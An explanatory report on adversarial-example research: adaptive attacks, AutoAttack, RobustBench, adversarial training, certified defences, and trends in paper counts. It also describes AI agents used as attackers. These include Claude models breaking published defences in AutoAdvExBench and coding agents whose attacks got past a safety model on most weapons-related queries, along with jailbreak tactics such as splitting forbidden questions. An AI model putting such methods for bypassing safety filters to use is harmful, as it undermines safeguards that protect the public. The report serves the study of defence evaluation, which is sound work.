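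### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Almost no one tested new defences this way in 2017, but about a third were tested this way in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry asked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness over a baseline model. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted the results, and the other did not reply.

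The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had chosen a loss function that could rank a failed attack above a successful one. Suppose an attack must fool both a classifier and a detector, and the attacker maximises the sum of the margins by which it fools each, where a negative margin means failure. Margins of 10 and −1 have a higher sum than margins of 1 and 1, but only the second pair fools both models, so even a perfect search for the highest sum could return a failed attack. Maximising the smaller of the two margins avoids this problem.

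One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient is useless to attackers. They can get around this by using the scores instead of the gradient, as black-box attacks do.

Tramèr and his co-workers concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

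### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In the same year, Croce and Hein automated a weaker kind of test. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the ratio of logit differences, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, for 100 steps each.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong labels, for 100 steps each.
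4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. The attacks make up for one another's weaknesses, since the second works even when logits are very large and the fourth needs no gradients. Auto-PGD chooses its own step sizes and the other settings are fixed, so the test needs no tuning, and bad tuning can't make a defence look strong. Testing an image that withstands all four attacks takes 1,900 gradient steps plus the fourth attack's queries.

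Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Researchers still used AutoAttack's four attacks in 2026, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

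RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack under common limits on perturbation size. Entries should have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, and these three rules roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients they exclude. Defences with provable guarantees are exempt. The leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy reached by any attack, because a new defence might withstand AutoAttack without being robust. For example, AutoAttack left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, but 30 restarts of Square Attack and another run of Auto-PGD reduced it to 7.40%.

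Three entries near the top show why the second figure matters. Each adds a component to an existing robust network.

| Added component | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

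All three additions appeared to help under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks showed that all three networks did worse than the originals. MeanSparse replaces small deviations from a unit's average activity with the average itself, which flattens the slopes, and BPDA restored them. The attack on the third network reused adversarial examples made against the original network it was built on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gave 75.28% as the best robust accuracy in July 2026, although the leaderboard had lowered that score by April.

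### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the main defence that has survived this scrutiny. Mądry and colleagues set it out as a min-max problem:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε]

The attacker maximises the loss inside the brackets, and the trainer adjusts the weights to minimise the result. For each batch of images, the computer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images that PGD produced. Training on FGSM examples works the same way, but uses a single step to approximate the maximum.

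Suppose one set of weights gives an image a loss of 0.1, which an attack can raise to 3, and another gives it a loss of 0.4, which an attack can raise only to 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first set, which has the lower loss on the unaltered image. Adversarial training minimises the loss under attack, so it would select the second. Across many examples, such choices lower accuracy on unaltered images.

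Bunzel measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models on RobustBench. The table covers those for which Bunzel had the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture.

| Images and budget | Models compared | Average change in normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
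| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

Bunzel also reports larger gaps, such as 12 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by comparing the models with the best classifier of any design. Those gaps reflect differences in architecture and training data as well as the accuracy lost by making a model robust. That loss has also shrunk for the leading CIFAR-10 models. Mądry and colleagues' network has an accuracy of 87.14% on unaltered images, while the most robust network of 2024 has 93.68%, close to the 94.78% of the ordinary network on the leaderboard.

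### Proofs instead of attacks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label of a particular image. Some methods calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could reach under any allowed change. If the correct label's lowest possible logit is above every other label's highest, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Randomised smoothing labels many noisy copies of an image and chooses the most common label. A larger majority guarantees the result against a larger L2 change, with a small chance of error from the sampling. These guarantees hold only for the stated norm and budget, and obtaining them has greatly reduced accuracy. The one verifiably robust network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Its proven robust accuracy at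 8/255 is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, by year of publication, according to RobustBench. Each model's accuracy is measured under the best known attack on it. No model set a new record in 2022.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Normal accuracy | Extra training images |
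|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Additional real images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Additional real images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Additional real images |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

Much of the progress came with extra data and larger networks. The best network trained only on CIFAR-10's images reaches 58.09%. In April 2026 the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 network first in June 2026. Someone may have trained a better network without submitting it.

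In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the record holders, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), doubt that more computing power will close the gap. With ten PGD steps on each batch, a round of training already takes about nine times the usual computation. The team trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, then fitted formulas to predict how robustness would grow. The formulas predict that robustness will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. On 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, that would take some 3,000 years.

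People may not do better than 90% either. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8/255 aimed at a robust network can sometimes alter what a person sees. If the 10% estimate is right, a network could score 100% only by giving some images labels that people would reject. The prediction about computing power is less certain, because it extrapolates far beyond any network the team trained and assumes that training methods stay the same.

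### Language models as attackers

Breaking a defence is a good test for an AI agent, because a program can check the result by measuring the model's accuracy on the altered images. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most still did not run after a few hours' work, often because they depended on outdated software. The researchers got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse.

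The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must return altered images. It succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The researchers split the job into four tasks and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each one:

1. Run the defended model on an image (31 defences).
2. Make the whole calculation differentiable, so that it has gradients (22).
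3. Carry out a working FGSM attack (13).
4. Extend it to PGD (11).

On the second task, the agent usually failed when a defence contained a step with no gradient and no obvious substitute. It once invented a gradient that was just the sum of the pixel values. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. None of the language models in that test broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

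The table combines these first results, from March 2025, with those that Carlini and colleagues published in the final version that July.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The real defences were harder to break mainly because their code was messier than that of the exercises, which used the same kinds of defence. Some of the real defences already had published attacks, but giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its results. The researchers warn that a successful attack doesn't always refute the original defence, because some of the versions tested were simplified or poorly tuned.

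No one appears to have published scores for newer models on this benchmark, so the 37% probably understates what agents could do in late 2026. *Claudini* describes a related test in which coding agents devised new attacks on language models. Their best method got past a safety model on up to 80% of queries about weapons of mass destruction, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

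## How many attacks and papers there are, and why the number grew

Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many of the defences in the previous section, also kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. It covered arXiv, the online archive where most machine-learning research first appears. Carlini (2018) put the total at "1000+" on a web page last updated in November 2019. The list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to *New pages*, from Waseda University in Japan. A research group there has continued it, adding 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

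### Papers per year

These totals are enough to work out average rates, though not a figure for each calendar year.

| Period | Papers added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to November 2019 | over 1,000 | about 170 |
| November 2019 to September 2025 | about 12,700 | about 2,200 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 | about 2,900 |

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, an undated talk that seems to come from 2024, Carlini said researchers had written "over nine thousand papers in ten years". If so, more than a quarter of the papers in the list's final total date from its last year or two, and the rate by then was probably above the 2,200 average.

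The number of papers shows little sign of further growth within the past year. The continuation lists an average of about 228 a month from mid-September 2025 to March 2026. It lists 241 for April, 341 for May and 295 for June, then 220 for July and 226 for August, almost the same as the earlier average.

Part of the long-term growth must reflect the growth of machine learning. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of AI agents as attackers, Carlini and colleagues collected 612,495 papers posted to arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier found just over 10,000, about 1 in 60, that might concern adversarial examples. arXiv received well over a million papers in that time, so the collection probably covered only computer science and related subjects.

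A single share for a whole decade doesn't show whether research on adversarial examples grew faster than the rest of machine learning. The average rate in the last row of the table is about 17 times the rate in the first. If machine learning as a whole grew by a similar factor, adversarial examples kept a steady share of it, and their growth needs no special explanation. Checking this would require yearly totals for both, counted in the same way.

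### What the recent count includes

The Waseda group selects papers with a text classifier that it trained on Carlini's list. The classifier scores each new paper from 0% to 100% based on the words in its text, giving more weight to words that few papers use. The group selects papers that score at least 40%.

On papers that the group had kept out of training, the classifier achieved an AUC of 0.998, which means it scores a randomly chosen relevant paper above a randomly chosen irrelevant one 99.8% of the time. Errors can still add up, because there are far more irrelevant papers than relevant ones. If the classifier wrongly accepted 0.5% of 10,000 irrelevant papers in a month, it would add 50 false entries. The August list includes two papers that scored below 50%, one on a mathematical game about dividing defensive resources and one on measurements of Spectre, a flaw in computer processors.

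Most of the other entries do concern the security of AI systems, but many have nothing to do with images. Some are about poisoning. Others are about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, or about prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads while doing a task. Sorting the 226 August entries by their titles gives this rough division:

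| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images or camera input, and resistance to them | about 65 | 29% |
| Other security of image models, such as poisoned training data | 16 | 7% |
| Language models and agents | 92 | 41% |
| Everything else, such as malware, speech and network traffic | 53 | 23% |

A paper's subject isn't always clear from its title, and the first figure could be about five too high. The share depends strongly on the cut-off. About 25 of the 40 papers with scores of 90% or more concern altered images or camera input, compared with about 40 of the other 186.

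If August was a typical month, researchers now post about 800 papers a year on adversarial images. The yearly number has fallen if more than about 37% of the papers added to Carlini's list, which he described as unfiltered, between 2019 and 2025 concerned images. That seems quite possible, because there was much less research on the security of language models for most of that period.

### Twenty attacks and 102 implementations

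The number of papers is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because many papers propose defences or explanations, and many others try a known attack on a new kind of model. Lorenz (2024), who keeps a list modelled on Carlini's, names 19 common attack methods from 2014 to 2024, but the common test of transfer attacks described earlier included more than 100 of that type alone. No total can be exact, because it depends on how different two procedures must be to count as separate attacks.

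Such totals can mix up attacks, which are procedures, with implementations, which are the pieces of code that carry them out. The *AttackBench* comparison separates the two. Cinà and colleagues took code from six free libraries and, where they could, from the attacks' inventors. They counted an implementation separately for each norm, so an attack that works with two norms and appears in four libraries counts eight times. Counted this way, 20 attacks had 102 implementations.

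Cinà and colleagues ran each implementation on several networks, which multiplies the number again. They report more than 800 configurations and 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to only 650: 102 implementations on each of five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 on each of four ImageNet networks. Their table of attacks also has 22 rows instead of 20, perhaps because it lists three versions of Auto-PGD separately.

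### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench rates each attack by how close it comes to the best result among all tested attacks. For every image, it records the smallest perturbation with which the attack fooled the network. It plots the network's robust accuracy at each perturbation budget, and stronger attacks produce lower curves.

Cinà and colleagues also draw a curve for an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. This curve reaches zero at some budget ε₀. The score compares the areas under the two curves up to that point:

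score = (ordinary accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ordinary accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Suppose a network's ordinary accuracy is 90% and the best curve reaches zero at a budget of 2, so their product is 1.8. If the area under the best curve is 0.6 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.9, the score is (1.8 − 0.9)/(1.8 − 0.6), or 75%. An attack that always found the smallest known perturbation would score 100%. An attack's overall score is its average over all the networks for the same image collection.

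AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes together. It wraps the network in a program that counts the passes and keeps the best altered image, so the attack's own code doesn't have to change. Attacks that need a preset limit on how much the image can change, such as PGD, run with ten different limits to find the smallest one that works.

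This treats attacks of both general forms alike and doesn't depend on one arbitrary budget. But a score near 100% only means an attack nearly matched the best of those tested, and all of them might have missed a smaller perturbation. The scores also reflect default settings. Most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack normally take 10,000 steps for each value of c they try, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten them drastically, which may have lowered their scores.

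### Few attacks lead, and the code matters

Cinà and colleagues conclude that very few attacks beat all the others. The table gives their scores on CIFAR-10. As it runs, PDPGD, a 2021 attack, adjusts the balance between fooling the network and keeping the change small.

| Norm | Best attack | Score | Fifth-best attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | PDPGD | 39.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | EAD | 70% |
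| L2 | DDN, level with Auto-PGD | 92.9% | Fast Minimum-Norm | 90.8% |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% | PDPGD | 90.8% |

The conclusion best fits L0, where σ-zero was far ahead, though only five attacks competed. For L2, the top five attacks were within about two points of one another. The L-infinity results are the most useful for judging the growth of the literature, because most tests of defences use that norm. The basic iterative method of 2016 scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on ImageNet under L-infinity, while the best scores were 97.6% and 99.2%, so years of further research had improved on it by only one to three points, at least on these networks.

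In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD consistently did better than the other attacks.

The choice of implementation often mattered more than the choice of attack. With the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' version and 26% in the version in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The IBM version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its 2,000 passes before trying smaller budgets. The gap might be much smaller with more computing time.

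On ImageNet, the inventors' own version scored only 39.1% for L-infinity, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The inventors' code used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's used the ratio of logit differences.

There were also plain programming errors. Cinà and colleagues count five and describe three, all of which stop the program:

- The original code for an attack called BB crashes if its starting points don't fool the network on every image.
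- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails if an image's label number equals the number of classes.
- The L0 version of Fast Minimum-Norm in the Foolbox library tries to read beyond the end of a list.

Unlike a crash, a default setting that weakens an attack gives no sign that anything is wrong, so a researcher who uses it may mistakenly report that a defence works.

### Parts that fit together in many ways

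There are many attacks partly because researchers can choose each part of an attack separately. The attack problem has two general forms and four usual norms. Cinà and colleagues list three common losses: cross-entropy, the difference between two logits, and the ratio of logit differences. These choices give 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 variants. Allowing both targeted and untargeted attacks makes 48, and allowing either fixed or shrinking steps makes 96.

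Named attacks often differ in just this way. Seven of the 19 methods on Lorenz's timeline are FGSM itself or variants named after it, such as those that add momentum or resize the image. The leading attacks in AttackBench also share parts. Nearly all of them rescale or project the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and the best attack for each norm changes its step size during the run.

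Some new parts are real advances, such as σ-zero's smooth substitute for counting changed values, which helped it score 13 points more than the next-best L0 attack. Most combinations require less invention, because researchers only have to put existing parts together and test the result.

This explains how there can be so many attacks but not when they appeared. By 2016, researchers knew the two problem forms, the norms and two of the three losses, so the number of untried combinations should have been highest early on.

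### A gradient and a free library

Attacks are also easy to make. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini said in the 2024 talk, since both use the same gradient calculation. Carlini, who came from computer security, found this surprising. Nobody can run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program to find its bugs, so people have to look for them one at a time.

Free libraries remove most of the remaining work. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) lists three of the best known. Papernot, Goodfellow and others manage CleverHans, which offers attacks, defences and tests of both. IBM produced the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and the research group of Matthias Bethge, who co-invented the Boundary Attack, produced Foolbox. A researcher with a trained classifier can use any of these to run PGD in a few lines of code. In AttackBench, a PGD attack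 of about 1,000 steps took roughly 10 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics processor.

Defending a system takes more resources than attacking it. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points out that a university laboratory can show that a system is open to attack, but protecting it may mean redesigning hardware or changing a product already in use. Companies that do this work have little reason to publish the details.

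Zhang's counts of cited papers show few attack or defence papers until about 2015, and more attack than defence papers from about 2016. Free tools such as CleverHans, which appeared in 2016, are better seen as allowing rapid growth than as causing it. Deep learning was also spreading quickly in those years, and that alone could have drawn in more researchers.

### Comparisons that favour the newcomer

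A new attack usually has to beat older ones before a conference will accept the paper. Cinà and colleagues found that this test is often too easy, because the inventors of each new attack choose the conditions under which it seems to outperform its predecessors. They point to differences in the target networks, the measures of success, the code for the older attacks and the amount of computation.

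The choice of perturbation budget can decide which attack looks stronger. Suppose attack A leaves a network with 50% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 30% at 8/255, while attack B leaves it with 60% and 20%. A's inventors can report the smaller budget and B's the larger, and both can truthfully say that theirs is stronger. The amount of computation can also affect the comparison. An attack with five restarts of 100 steps makes about 1,000 forward and backward passes per image, so it should beat a single run of 100 steps, which makes about 200.

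Transfer attacks provide direct evidence that weaker methods get published. When researchers tested a series of newer gradient-based transfer attacks under the same conditions, nearly half did worse than an older one. Stricter comparisons would presumably have kept some of those papers from being published, or at least from presenting their attacks as improvements. Loose comparisons can't explain the papers about new kinds of models, though, because those papers often have no earlier attack to beat.

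### Defences and new models as targets

The cycle of defence and attack seems to account for few attack papers, even though every new defence gives attackers something to break. Attackers had broken little more than thirty published defences by 2025, while Carlini and colleagues' search for *AutoAdvExBench* found 1,652 papers that might be about defences. Most of these defences probably have no published attack that targets them in particular. The cycle may explain more of the defence papers, because each broken defence leaves the problem open for another attempt.

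New kinds of models are a more convincing explanation for the growth. Zhang argues that it is easier to publish an attack than a defence, because a known technique applied to a new target counts as a contribution. Every new model or interface provides another target. Even for images alone, the August 2026 list includes attacks on thermal cameras, chest X-ray classifiers, drone trackers, text-recognition software and robots that follow written instructions.

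The recent increase seems to come mainly from papers on language models and agents, and much of that work has nothing to do with small changes to images. If August is typical, language models account for nearly 1,200 of the 2,900 papers a year. That leaves about 1,700 on other subjects, fewer than the earlier average of 2,200 for all subjects.

Zhang's main evidence that researchers prefer attacks is a count of papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security. The reviews cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, the ratio was 4.64 to 1. Among those from four leading machine-learning and AI conferences, defence papers were slightly more common.

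These ratios depend heavily on which reviews are counted. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews together had 1.40 attack papers for each defence paper, but without that one review the figure drops to 1.10. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) used a different sample, of more than 400 papers from six leading conferences and journals over three years. About 74% of the papers from machine-learning venues were about defence, compared with 40% of those from vision venues. In both studies, vision researchers favour attacks more than machine-learning researchers do, but neither study shows that attacks dominate the whole literature.

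Zhang also considers the argument that the imbalance is justified because a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but doubts that it still applies to adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for more than a decade. If researchers were studying the threats first, the gap between attack and defence papers should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened.

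### "Basically exactly one way"

In the same talk, Carlini said that there is "basically exactly one way" to make adversarial examples, namely gradient descent. This seems hard to reconcile with thousands of papers and at least 24 variants of the basic problem. It also isn't literally true, because Square Attack, the one-pixel attack and the Boundary Attack never calculate a gradient.

Carlini's description fits white-box attacks well. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attacks and σ-zero all use the gradient of some score with respect to the pixel values. They differ in which score they use, how they limit the change to the image and how they take steps. The L-infinity results in AttackBench also support his description, since a simple attack from 2016 did nearly as well as the best one.

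Carlini argued that if one method finds the failures, testing a defence should be easy, but gave an example of researchers who had got it wrong in a then-recent paper at a top computer-security conference. Their defended classifier was right on 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and when Carlini ran the paper's own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was evidently moving in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

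The principle is simple, but using it properly is not. In AttackBench, two versions of the same attack could differ by more than 50 points. Much of the useful literature is about such details. Carlini said that he and others had written some 50 pages on how to test a defence correctly.

### Many papers and a problem that remains open

Carlini concluded in the talk that, after more than 9,000 papers, researchers still could not build a classifier that reliably tells a cat from guacamole when someone alters the picture slightly, a task that a five-year-old can do. Carlini showed that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had climbed steadily until 2020 and then levelled off. One possible reason, Carlini suggested, was that researchers had made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who has full access to the model and can change any pixel.

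Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini, take the argument further in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Without counting papers, they argue that a decade of effort brought slow progress even on small changes to images, which they call a "toy" problem, and that the field has since moved to language models, where progress is harder still. They give three reasons.

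The new problems are harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change is small and the label is wrong, and a program can check both. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, but harm has no formal definition. The attacker also has no natural limit, and may write any prompt and, in some studies, retrain the model.

They are also harder to solve. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow a gradient, but text consists of separate words or word fragments with nothing in between. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better jailbreaks by hand than programs do. So a defender can't rely on a program to search for the worst case in text, as they can with PGD for images.

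Finally, results are harder to evaluate. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it's harmless. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers can't be sure of repeating an earlier test. Carlini made a similar point when answering a question after the talk. Carlini could find out within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked, but knew of nobody who could do that for a language model.

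Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have turned to real threats after years of studying an artificial one. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images correctly, because a classifier should label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, while a language model should never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones.

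A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack and companies now add extra filters. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects ordinary users, but say it has hardly improved security against the most determined attackers. Evidence from image attacks on commercial chatbots is consistent with their view, since newer models resist old attacks better but still fail against newer ones. Rando and colleagues also say that layers of secret safeguards make independent testing harder.

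Results on images have also been better than the word "toy" and Carlini's account suggest. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about another eight percentage points between 2020 and 2024, so progress slowed but didn't stop. Some of the apparent lack of progress comes from better tests, which exposed defences that had never worked.

The number of papers also doesn't measure how hard researchers have tried to solve the problem. Carlini's count of 9,000 covers everything written about adversarial examples, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that only about one in six of the papers they found might be about defences.
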